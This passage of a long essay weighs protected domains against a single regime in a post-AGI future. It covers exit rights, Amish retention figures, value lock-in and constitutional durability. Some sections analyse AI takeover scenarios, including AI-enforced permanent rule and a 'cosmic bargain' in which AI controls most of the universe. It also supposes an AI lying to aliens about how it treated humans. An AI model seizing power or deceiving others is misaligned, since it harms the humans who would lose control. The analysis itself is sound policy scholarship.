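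The Supreme Court held that the tribe was immune from the suit and that the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 did not allow Martinez to sue tribal officials in federal court over the rule. It did not decide whether the rule was fair. Congress had provided only for habeas corpus, which lets someone in detention ask a judge to order their release. Federal courts could therefore help a person whom the tribe had locked up but not one it treated as inferior, which is about where Kukathas draws the line. The tribe did have a strong argument for being left alone. A small people that cannot decide who belongs to it may not survive as a people, and the United States government had a long record of destroying tribes while claiming to improve them.

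### What the Amish figures can tell us

Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, measured how many Amish children stay. They used a 1993 church directory from a settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, which listed 3,768 adult children, and classified each as Amish and living locally, Amish and living elsewhere, or not Amish.

| Year of birth | Men who were no longer Amish | Women who were no longer Amish |
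|---|---|---|
| **1928–1937** | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| **1938–1947** | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| **1948–1957** | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| **1958–1967** | 4.9% | 4.9% |

More recent estimates for the whole population are similar. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) counts about 421,200 Amish in North America and reports that, on average, at least 85% of their children join the church as young adults. The demographer Cory Anderson gave Penn State a similar figure and added that even people who leave tend to stay close to Amish communities.

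*Yoder* cannot explain most of the decline in departures in Geauga. Everyone born before 1958 had turned 14 before the decision, and by then the share leaving had already fallen from nearly a third to about a ninth. Isolation doesn't explain the decline well either. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31% to 17%, and many more men took factory jobs, often alongside outsiders. The young people who saw the most of the outside world were the least likely to join it, which counts against the idea that the Amish stay only because they know nothing else.

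Other evidence suggests seclusion does matter. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, a repost of a news report, gives defection rates below 6% for the more traditional Amish and about 50% for the most progressive. The more traditional groups tend to live in more secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant and intimidating. But strict groups may also inspire more loyalty or give their members more help, so the comparison does not show whether members stay because they are content or because they are afraid to leave.

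In the Geauga data, Greksa and Korbin were unsure about 29% of the people they counted as no longer Amish, some of whom may have moved to other settlements. If all of that 29% had moved, the share of adult children who left would fall from 8.3% to about 5.9%. The directory also does not distinguish people who never joined the church from people who joined and later left. The church excommunicates and shuns the second group, often cutting them off completely from their families, whereas those who never join just see less of their families. A young adult who joins at 20 and has doubts at 30 therefore has much more to lose by leaving than someone who never joined.

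Hardly anyone joins the Amish from outside. The blog Amish America describes a study in which Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff searched 71 church directories, covering about 90% of the Amish, and found only 154 converts in nearly a century. The Amish do not seek converts, and an outsider has to learn a new language and way of life. Still, if people chose mainly by comparing the two ways of life, we would expect more movement in both directions. Birth seems to decide which way of life most people follow, as it does in other religions and countries. High retention therefore shows that the Amish are good at keeping their members, but not how well those members live or what they would have chosen with more schooling and without the threat of losing their families.

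### Beings who cannot leave or complain

Animals cannot use an exit right, because they cannot compare the laws of two domains or ask to move. Kukathas's rescue agents would not help a pig, since it cannot appoint one. Someone else would have to appoint a guardian for it, and would first need to believe that pigs matter and have some idea of what is good for them. The domains where animals most need guardians would be the least likely to provide them.

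*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that the meaning of exit becomes unclear in a world of digital minds and very long journeys. Suppose someone wants to emigrate to a star ten light years away. Their news from there is already ten years old, and the trip takes at least another ten, so the information behind their choice will be at least twenty years out of date when they arrive.

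A right to exit would be worthless for digital minds unless it also limited copying. If a mind asked to leave, its owner could let it go, then restart a backup from the previous day and keep that copy working. The owner could do this every time a copy asked to leave and never run short of workers. But limiting copying would mean interfering in how the domain makes its inhabitants.

The owner of a domain could also make minds that never ask for anything different because they want the life they are given. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), an animal bred to want to be eaten recommends parts of itself to diners. One diner is appalled, and another replies that this is better than eating an animal that does not want to be eaten. People who think a good life consists of getting what one wants may find it hard to say what is wrong with this, while those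 who think some lives are degrading however much a person likes them will side with the first diner. Philosophers face a similar problem with people whose circumstances have taught them to want only what they can get. Those people could once have wanted other things, whereas a designer could leave those desires out from the start.

Training a mind to report that it is content also does not necessarily make it content. In a domain full of minds trained this way, no one would leave or complain, whether they were happy or in agony. The Amish retention figures are hard to interpret, but an Amish teenager is at least able to leave.

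### Why suffering-focused views fear both arrangements

Some moral views give suffering much more weight than happiness. On the most extreme, only suffering counts. On others, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh the worst suffering, or a large enough amount of suffering. On the mildest, it takes a great deal of happiness to make up for a little agony.

People with these views worry about unsupervised domains because happiness in the good ones may do little or nothing to compensate for a terrible one. Each new domain also gives someone cruel, fanatical or careless another chance to control a territory that nobody else may enter. But a single regime with bad values could make life terrible for everyone, with nobody outside to stop it or shelter its victims.

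Which arrangement is worse depends on one's moral view. Suppose any government, whatever its size, has a 0.1% chance of filling its territory with suffering, and the harm is proportional to the size of the territory. The table compares a single regime with a thousand domains of equal size whose chances of going wrong are independent. The worst case is that suffering fills all of humanity's territory.

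| | A thousand domains | A single regime |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that any territory is filled with suffering** | 63% | 0.1% |
| **Chance of at least 1% of the worst case** | About one in nine million | 0.1% |
| **Expected suffering, as a share of the worst case** | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness could make up for even one such domain has a strong reason to prefer the single regime. Someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering only up to a certain total might prefer the domains, because at least ten of them would have to go wrong before the total reached 1% of the worst case. Someone who just wants as little suffering as possible has no reason to prefer either.

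The assumption of equal 0.1% chances is the weakest part of this example. A thousand domains would probably include some run by groups that a united humanity would never put in charge of anything, which would raise the average risk. A single ruler might have won power by being ruthless, and that would raise the risk under one ruler. The domains could also go wrong for a shared reason, in which case the figure of one in nine million would be far too low.

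### Prohibitions, inspection and refuge

A short list of universal prohibitions would deal most directly with the worst domains. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, people agree more easily about what would be a disaster than about what it means to flourish. A list that banned slavery, torture and the confinement of people who want to leave might therefore win wide support. However, any authority enforcing it would need power inside every domain.

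Kukathas warns that even a very short list can grow into a complete political philosophy. He compares the Federation with a Union of Liberty, which enforces its ban on aggression inside every community. Since nobody may lose a liberty without consenting, the Union has to close religious communities that restrict their members' property or movement without their agreement, and overrule provinces that impose tariffs, prohibit drugs or make schooling compulsory. Somebody must also decide what counts as aggression, since parents restrict their children's liberty every day and some have them circumcised. Kukathas concludes that the Union needs a court with final authority, and that the most powerful communities would probably capture it. He finds both societies unattractive but prefers the Federation, because he thinks nobody should hold power from which no dissent is possible.

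He also claims there is no third option, which seems too strong. A list of forbidden acts can include slavery and confinement without covering tariffs. A court would still have to interpret the list, but powerful groups would have less to gain from capturing a court that could rule only on slavery and confinement. *The Liberal Archipelago* itself comes close to such a list, since the only act it forbids is interfering with exit.

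American history gives some support to both sides. Kukathas observes that the most libertarian constitution the world has known made room for slavery. Worse, it required free states to hand back people who had escaped, so a rule binding on every state took away the refuge that his Federation would have allowed. The same union later abolished slavery nationwide, after a civil war, when the slave states had shown little sign of doing so themselves.

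A list of universal prohibitions can wrongly leave something out. The victims are then no worse off than they would be without a list, unless people take the omission as permission. A list can also ban something harmless, and that error affects every domain. France stopped punishing sex between men in 1791, while England kept the death penalty for it until 1861. If the European powers had agreed on a list in 1850, it might well have required France to punish sex between men again. This is a reason to keep the list short. If each item has an independent 95% chance of being right, a list of five has a 77% chance of containing no mistake, and a list of twenty only 36%.

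Inspection requires less agreement if the inspectors only report what they find. For example, they could speak privately to every adult once a year and ask whether they want to leave. This would help captives who cannot get a message out, but not people too frightened or too well trained to answer honestly. To inspect a farm or a data centre, the inspectors would also need a standard for which beings can suffer and how to tell. If the standard were wrong, they might approve a domain full of suffering beings, and outsiders would stop worrying about it. Using several teams with rival standards would make that less likely. No domain would have to change its way of life because of one team's theory, but the reports alone would not free anyone.

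Guaranteeing that people who leave will be taken in elsewhere involves the fewest shared values. In the Federation, outsiders may take in people who escape, but nobody has to. A guarantee would oblige some domain to accept them and probably to pay for housing and education. A former Amish 18-year-old could finish high school, and a woman leaving a violent marriage could live somewhere her relatives could not reach her. This answers part of Okin's objection without telling any community how to raise its children, but only for people who know about the offer. It would not have helped Julia Martinez. The guarantee might also slow reform, since the people who leave are often the ones who would have argued for change. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

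The rules for reception could also be wrong. If the minimum age for choosing to leave were too high, teenagers would stay trapped, and if it were too low, strangers could lure children away from good parents. These errors are serious, but they would not change everyday life for most people who stay, and domains could try different ages before agreeing on one. Domains could not experiment this way under a universal prohibition.

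Reception is therefore the least risky remedy for people who can leave and want to. Outsiders have to decide what counts as good treatment for those who cannot leave, and they have to decide more for beings that are less able to speak for themselves. Animals and digital minds would be safe only in domains whose members already cared about them, unless the common rules covered them too. To extend the rules that far, the people writing them would have to settle at least part of the question of whose suffering counts, which domains were supposed to leave open.

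## Whether protection would last, and which choice is harder to undo

A right to leave a domain, or to find refuge in another, helps people only while somebody honours it. Such guarantees would have to outlast the people who made them, and perhaps their governments too. But a guarantee strong enough to last could also keep a mistake in place. Each side of the debate claims that its arrangement would be easier to undo.

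### Merging later or dividing later

Defenders of domains say that separate communities can merge once people learn which values are best, but that nobody can bring back a way of life after it has disappeared. The Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, are a possible example. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209. Forethought puts the number killed at about 200,000 and notes that the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Few Cathar writings survive, so historians rely heavily on the records of inquisitors, and anything the Cathars understood better than their neighbours is probably lost.

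Some losses are easier to reverse. Almost nobody spoke Hebrew as a first language in 1850, but millions do now, because Jews had kept using it for prayer and scholarship and had preserved an enormous number of texts. A civilisation that kept good records, or stored copies of digital minds, might be able to restore many abandoned ways of life if it wanted to. But a society that has settled on one set of values has little reason to revive the ones it considers mistaken, so it may never use what it stored.

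Domains can merge only if their members are in contact, can give up their borders and are still willing to change their minds. East and West Germany met these conditions in 1990, after 41 years as separate states. Unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the number of domains grows. If each of ten domains has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to merge, the chance that all ten agree is about 35%. With a hundred domains, it is about 0.003%. This is less of a problem if the willing domains can merge without the rest, since they would hold 90% of the resources on average, unless a single holdout can do serious harm.

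Defenders of a shared path say that one authority can hand out power later, but nobody can call back domains that have permanent rights or are very far away. They are clearly right about distance. Suppose a ship of settlers leaves at 99% of the speed of light, and the authority changes its mind a year later. A radio message would take another 99 years to reach the ship, which would by then be 99 light years away.

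An authority will devolve power only if its rulers want to or its subjects can make them. The British government created a parliament for Scotland in 1999, two years after Scottish voters voted out every MP of the party that opposed the idea. People living under a world dictator could not vote their ruler out. Forethought allows that a dictator might give up power or reflect at length on their values, but thinks such reflection would be less likely than in an open society, because a dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument.

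The power to devolve might also go unused when people needed it most, because rulers with bad values would probably see no reason to use it. A domain with bad values could be just as unwilling to change, though it would control only its own share.

If the people in charge can change, the shared path has the advantage in the long run, because it would be easier to undo. One willing government in a thousand years would be enough to divide the galaxies, but distant settlers could not be brought closer together even if everyone wanted it. The shared path loses this advantage if a regime can stop such a government from ever taking office.

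### How lock-in could become possible

No regime has managed that so far. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and inventions, invasions and famines upset their plans. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, and compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control.

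*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that permanent rule is feasible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. In the paper, a feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. The feature can still change over time, so an economy bound to alternate forever between boom and slump would count as locked in.

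A regime that wanted to last would have to keep its goals from drifting. The meaning of a written constitution drifts because judges apply old words to new cases. A regime could instead store an AI that understood its founders' intentions in detail, and consult it whenever a dispute arose. Storing the AI safely would be relatively easy. If the regime kept ten copies, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction each year, and replaced any that were lost, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 10^−30, so an order to delete them all would be a far more likely threat.

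The regime would also need obedient enforcers. In November 1989, border guards in East Berlin opened a crossing to a crowd instead of shooting. AI police loyal only to the constitution would not give in to a crowd, and they could watch for anyone building machines with other loyalties. Forethought imagines Stalin making an AI copy of himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with more copies. A later regime might not need much surveillance if it could design its citizens to approve of it.

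Outside shocks would still occur, but they could become rarer. If humanity had already discovered every important technology, no new invention could upset the balance of power, and advanced AI could predict and manage floods and epidemics. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that a dominant enough institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It would need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power, and the means to defend itself. They also assume that people can give an AI a precise goal and make sure it keeps that goal, which nobody can do reliably yet.

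Some of these mechanisms would help one regime keep everything, while others would help domains keep what they have.

| Mechanism | Effect on a single regime | Effect on protected domains |
|---|---|---|
| **Global concentration of power** | Removes rivals who might overthrow it | Leaves domains dependent on the ruler's goodwill |
| **Defence much easier than attack** | Makes breakaway regions hard to retake | Lets weak domains hold their borders without a ruler |
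| **AI that enforces a constitution or treaty** | Keeps officials loyal to the founders' rules | Keeps each domain's laws fixed and can enforce treaties between domains |
| **Rulers who live indefinitely** | Ends changes of leader through death | Has the same effect inside each domain |
| **Designing citizens' values** | Removes the wish to rebel | Removes the wish to leave or merge |
| **No important inventions left to make** | Ends upheaval from new technology | Preserves the borders if defence is ahead at that point |

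If star systems are easy to defend, the rule for handing them out matters a great deal. Letting groups keep whatever they claim first would favour the most powerful groups, and an auction would favour the richest.

People may also be able to alter their own beliefs directly. Forethought gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to become unshakeably certain of a faith, and warns that communities might strongly pressure their members to do something similar. Members of such a domain could talk to their neighbours indefinitely without changing their minds, so moral arguments would never persuade the domain to merge. The other domains could ban this kind of self-modification, but the believers would regard the ban as an attack on their religion.

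Competition might make lock-in harder than these arguments suggest. A group that carefully checks the loyalty of every new AI could grow more slowly than one that hardly cares what its successors want, and the careless group might end up with most of the resources. Hanson adds in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so no lock-in would last forever. But a billion years is longer than animals have existed, so this limit would hardly help anyone living under such a power.

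### How long guarantees have lasted

History can show only how guarantees fare when people enforce them. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, finds that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years. *Well Constituted Constitutions* (University of Illinois, 2007) reports an earlier estimate from the same project, an average of 16 years, with about 10 years for a typical African constitution and 12.4 for those in Latin America. Ginsburg said that many constitutions fail soon after they are adopted.

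If constitutions faced the same risk of ending every year, a median lifespan of 19 years would imply a yearly risk of about 3.6%, and only about one in 38 would last a century. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require a yearly risk about fifty times lower. But constitutions that survive their early years may be safer, and a guarantee can outlive the document that contains it. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791 but still uses a much-amended version of its 1804 civil code.

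Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), identifies ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions and finds that wars and other crises also destabilise them. Their book argues that good design can substantially lower the risk. Constitutions tend to last longer if many groups take part in making them, if they are detailed, and if they are fairly easy to amend. This last finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect domains with an unalterable charter, because people who cannot amend a constitution may replace it.

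Germany's 1949 constitution has the best-known unamendable clause, which protects the principle of human dignity, the basic principles of democracy, and the division of the country into states. The drafters remembered that in 1933 the Nazis had used the previous constitution's amendment procedure, along with arrests and intimidation, to give Hitler the power to make laws alone. In more than 75 years, the Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under the clause. In 1970 it upheld one that allowed secret surveillance without court review, although three judges dissented. In 2009 it cited the clause as a limit on how much power Germany may transfer to the European Union.

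The clause may have deterred worse proposals, but no government determined to abolish democracy has tested it. The constitution will also lapse, by its own terms, if the German people freely adopt a new one, and lawyers disagree about whether the new one would have to keep the protected principles.

Similar clauses have failed elsewhere. In 1884 France banned any proposal to abolish the republican form of government. In July 1940, weeks after Germany defeated France, the French parliament gave Marshal Pétain the power to write a new constitution, and he replaced the republic with an authoritarian state. Honduras limited its presidents to one term and made that limit unamendable. In 2015 its supreme court set the limit aside, and the sitting president won a second term two years later.

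The Black Hills are closer to a protected domain. In 1868, after a war in which the Sioux forced the United States Army to abandon several forts, the two sides signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie. The treaty set aside land, including the Black Hills in what is now South Dakota, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. The Sioux could give up land only if three quarters of their adult men signed.

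An army expedition found gold in the hills in 1874. The government tried to buy them, failed, and stopped keeping miners out. After war broke out in 1876, Congress threatened to cut off the food rations that many Sioux had come to depend on unless they surrendered the hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed, but Congress took the land anyway in February 1877, less than nine years after the guarantee.

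In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation, which came to more than $100 million with interest. The Sioux refused the money because they want the land, and the unclaimed fund has since grown to well over $1 billion. The United States Constitution, the oldest national constitution still in use, was in force throughout and makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. The survival of a framework therefore does not guarantee that promises made under it will be kept.

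Other guarantees have done better. In 1921 the League of Nations left the Åland Islands under Finnish rule, although most islanders wanted to join Sweden. Finland agreed to protect their Swedish language and control of local land. The islands are still autonomous, 80 years after the League dissolved. Finland has never had much to gain by breaking its promise, and Sweden would notice if it did. Two cases are too few to show how often such promises last, but they suggest a domain is safer if its guarantor does not want what is inside it and somebody else is watching.

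### A human share of the universe

Some people think humanity may have to bargain with AI much more powerful than itself. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a "cosmic bargain" in which humans accept a limited share of the universe in exchange for survival, and AI gets the rest. The human share would be a protected domain that the AI could take at any time.

Humans would have the most leverage before the bargain took effect. While they control the development of AI, they can refuse to release a system, and during the transition each side might be able to destroy the other. That leverage would shrink once the AI could defend itself and run its own factories and power stations. Humans would then be in the position of the Sioux in 1877, who were relying on a promise made when breaking it would have hurt the army much more.

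Trade might give the AI a reason to keep its word, but only while humans had something it wanted. It might also want a reputation for honouring deals with the weak, so that other powerful agents would trust it. That works only if there are other agents and they can find out what it did. An AI that met aliens a billion years later could lie to them about how it had treated humans. More speculatively, the AI might respect the wishes of human-friendly agents elsewhere in the universe without ever contacting them, but this depends on disputed theories of rational choice.

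An AI might also lose very little by leaving humans alone. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even slight concern for people could therefore be enough for an AI to give up the Earth. MacAskill describes an AI that takes over without violence and lets humans keep a flourishing sovereign society on Earth, while it controls the resources beyond the solar system. But the AI would need the Earth most at the beginning, when nearly all its mines, factories and power stations were here. If it built up industry elsewhere first, this arrangement might become safer over time.

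It would be difficult to check whether the AI meant to keep its promise, and *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes this as a dilemma. If people cannot read the AI's mind, they have no reason to trust its offer. If they can read it well enough to verify the offer, they could probably build an AI that shares their values, so they would not need to bargain.

The dilemma is real but perhaps somewhat weaker than stated. Inspectors might be able to confirm that an AI will stay out of the solar system without being able to write down everything humans care about, much as an auditor can check a bank's reserves without knowing how to run a bank. But they would also have to be sure that the AI's successors would keep the promise, and the methods of preserving goals needed for that would also make it easier for some humans to rule the others forever.

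A cosmic bargain would be especially hard to undo. It is meant to settle the division of the universe once, so if humans later found they had asked for too little, they would have no leverage left to reopen it. They might not even get to negotiate, since a superintelligent AI might simply make an offer for them to accept or refuse.

### Guarantees that expire

People could choose guarantees with an end date instead of permanent ones or none at all. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He had worked out from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any given time would be dead within that period. About half of national constitutions happen to have ended by that age, though often through coups and crises.

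Forethought recommends a modern version for major new laws and institutions, especially those that govern AI rights and space resources. A reauthorisation clause would end the law after, say, 20 years unless people renewed it. The limit could also be a set amount of computation, which makes sense if digital minds can go through centuries' worth of debate in a few months. Jefferson's point about generations would be weaker if people lived forever, but MacAskill suspects that over long enough periods we should treat someone's future self as a different person.

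Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join a project led by the United States. Intelsat's members could still use the satellites during the negotiations, but people in a domain that might lose its territory at the next review would find it harder to plan. MacAskill also concedes that groups might spend huge amounts of resources competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal.

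Temporary restrictions look most attractive for unclaimed resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. Forethought adds that the rules could take effect only once the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's, or that a treaty could allow travel beyond the solar system only for science. Because governments expect no rapid expansion into space for decades, they might find such rules easy to accept now, but they are also unlikely to discuss them seriously.

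The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is an encouraging precedent. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the treaty froze their claims without deciding who was right. A later agreement banned mining. From 2048 any of the treaty's voting members can call for a review, but the ban will generally continue until countries agree on binding rules to replace it. This is safer than automatic expiry, which could start a race for territory on the day the ban ran out. But Antarctica is a very hard place to mine, and the temptation to break a ban on claiming galaxies would be far greater. Hanson's worry about how powerful the authority enforcing a pause would have to be therefore applies here too.

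For domains that already exist, making guarantees easier to revise also makes protection less reliable. Suppose society reviews every guarantee once a generation. Under a lenient rule, such as a simple majority, each review ends 20% of the good guarantees and 60% of the bad ones. Under a strict rule, which requires a large supermajority, each review ends 2% of the good guarantees and 10% of the bad ones.

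| | Good guarantees that survive | Bad guarantees that survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient rule, after 5 reviews** | 33% | 1% |
| **Strict rule, after 5 reviews** | 90% | 59% |
| **Strict rule, after 50 reviews** | 36% | 0.5% |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a high threshold mainly delays the end of guarantees. The strict rule eventually separates good guarantees from bad ones about as well as the lenient rule, but takes ten times as many generations. People in a good domain would welcome the delay, but it would keep people in a bad one trapped for longer. Both rules also depend on voters being able to tell good guarantees from bad ones, because no threshold would help if voters ended both kinds at the same rate.

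Periodic renewal can also become a formality. The United States passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 to protect Black voters. Some of its strongest provisions, which were due to expire after five years, required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress renewed these provisions four times, most recently in 2006 for another 25 years, but kept a list of places based on data from the 1960s and 1970s. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out the formula behind the list because it was out of date, and the approval requirement stopped working. Congress had kept the protection going for 48 years without doing the rethinking that an expiry date is supposed to force.

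A charter could make the right to leave and the safety of inhabited planets very hard to repeal, but let claims to empty galaxies lapse unless people renewed them. A mistake about the galaxies would then be easier to correct, and nobody would lose a home when a claim lapsed. But domains would have a strong motive to settle as much territory as possible before each deadline, so the charter would also have to limit how fast they expanded.
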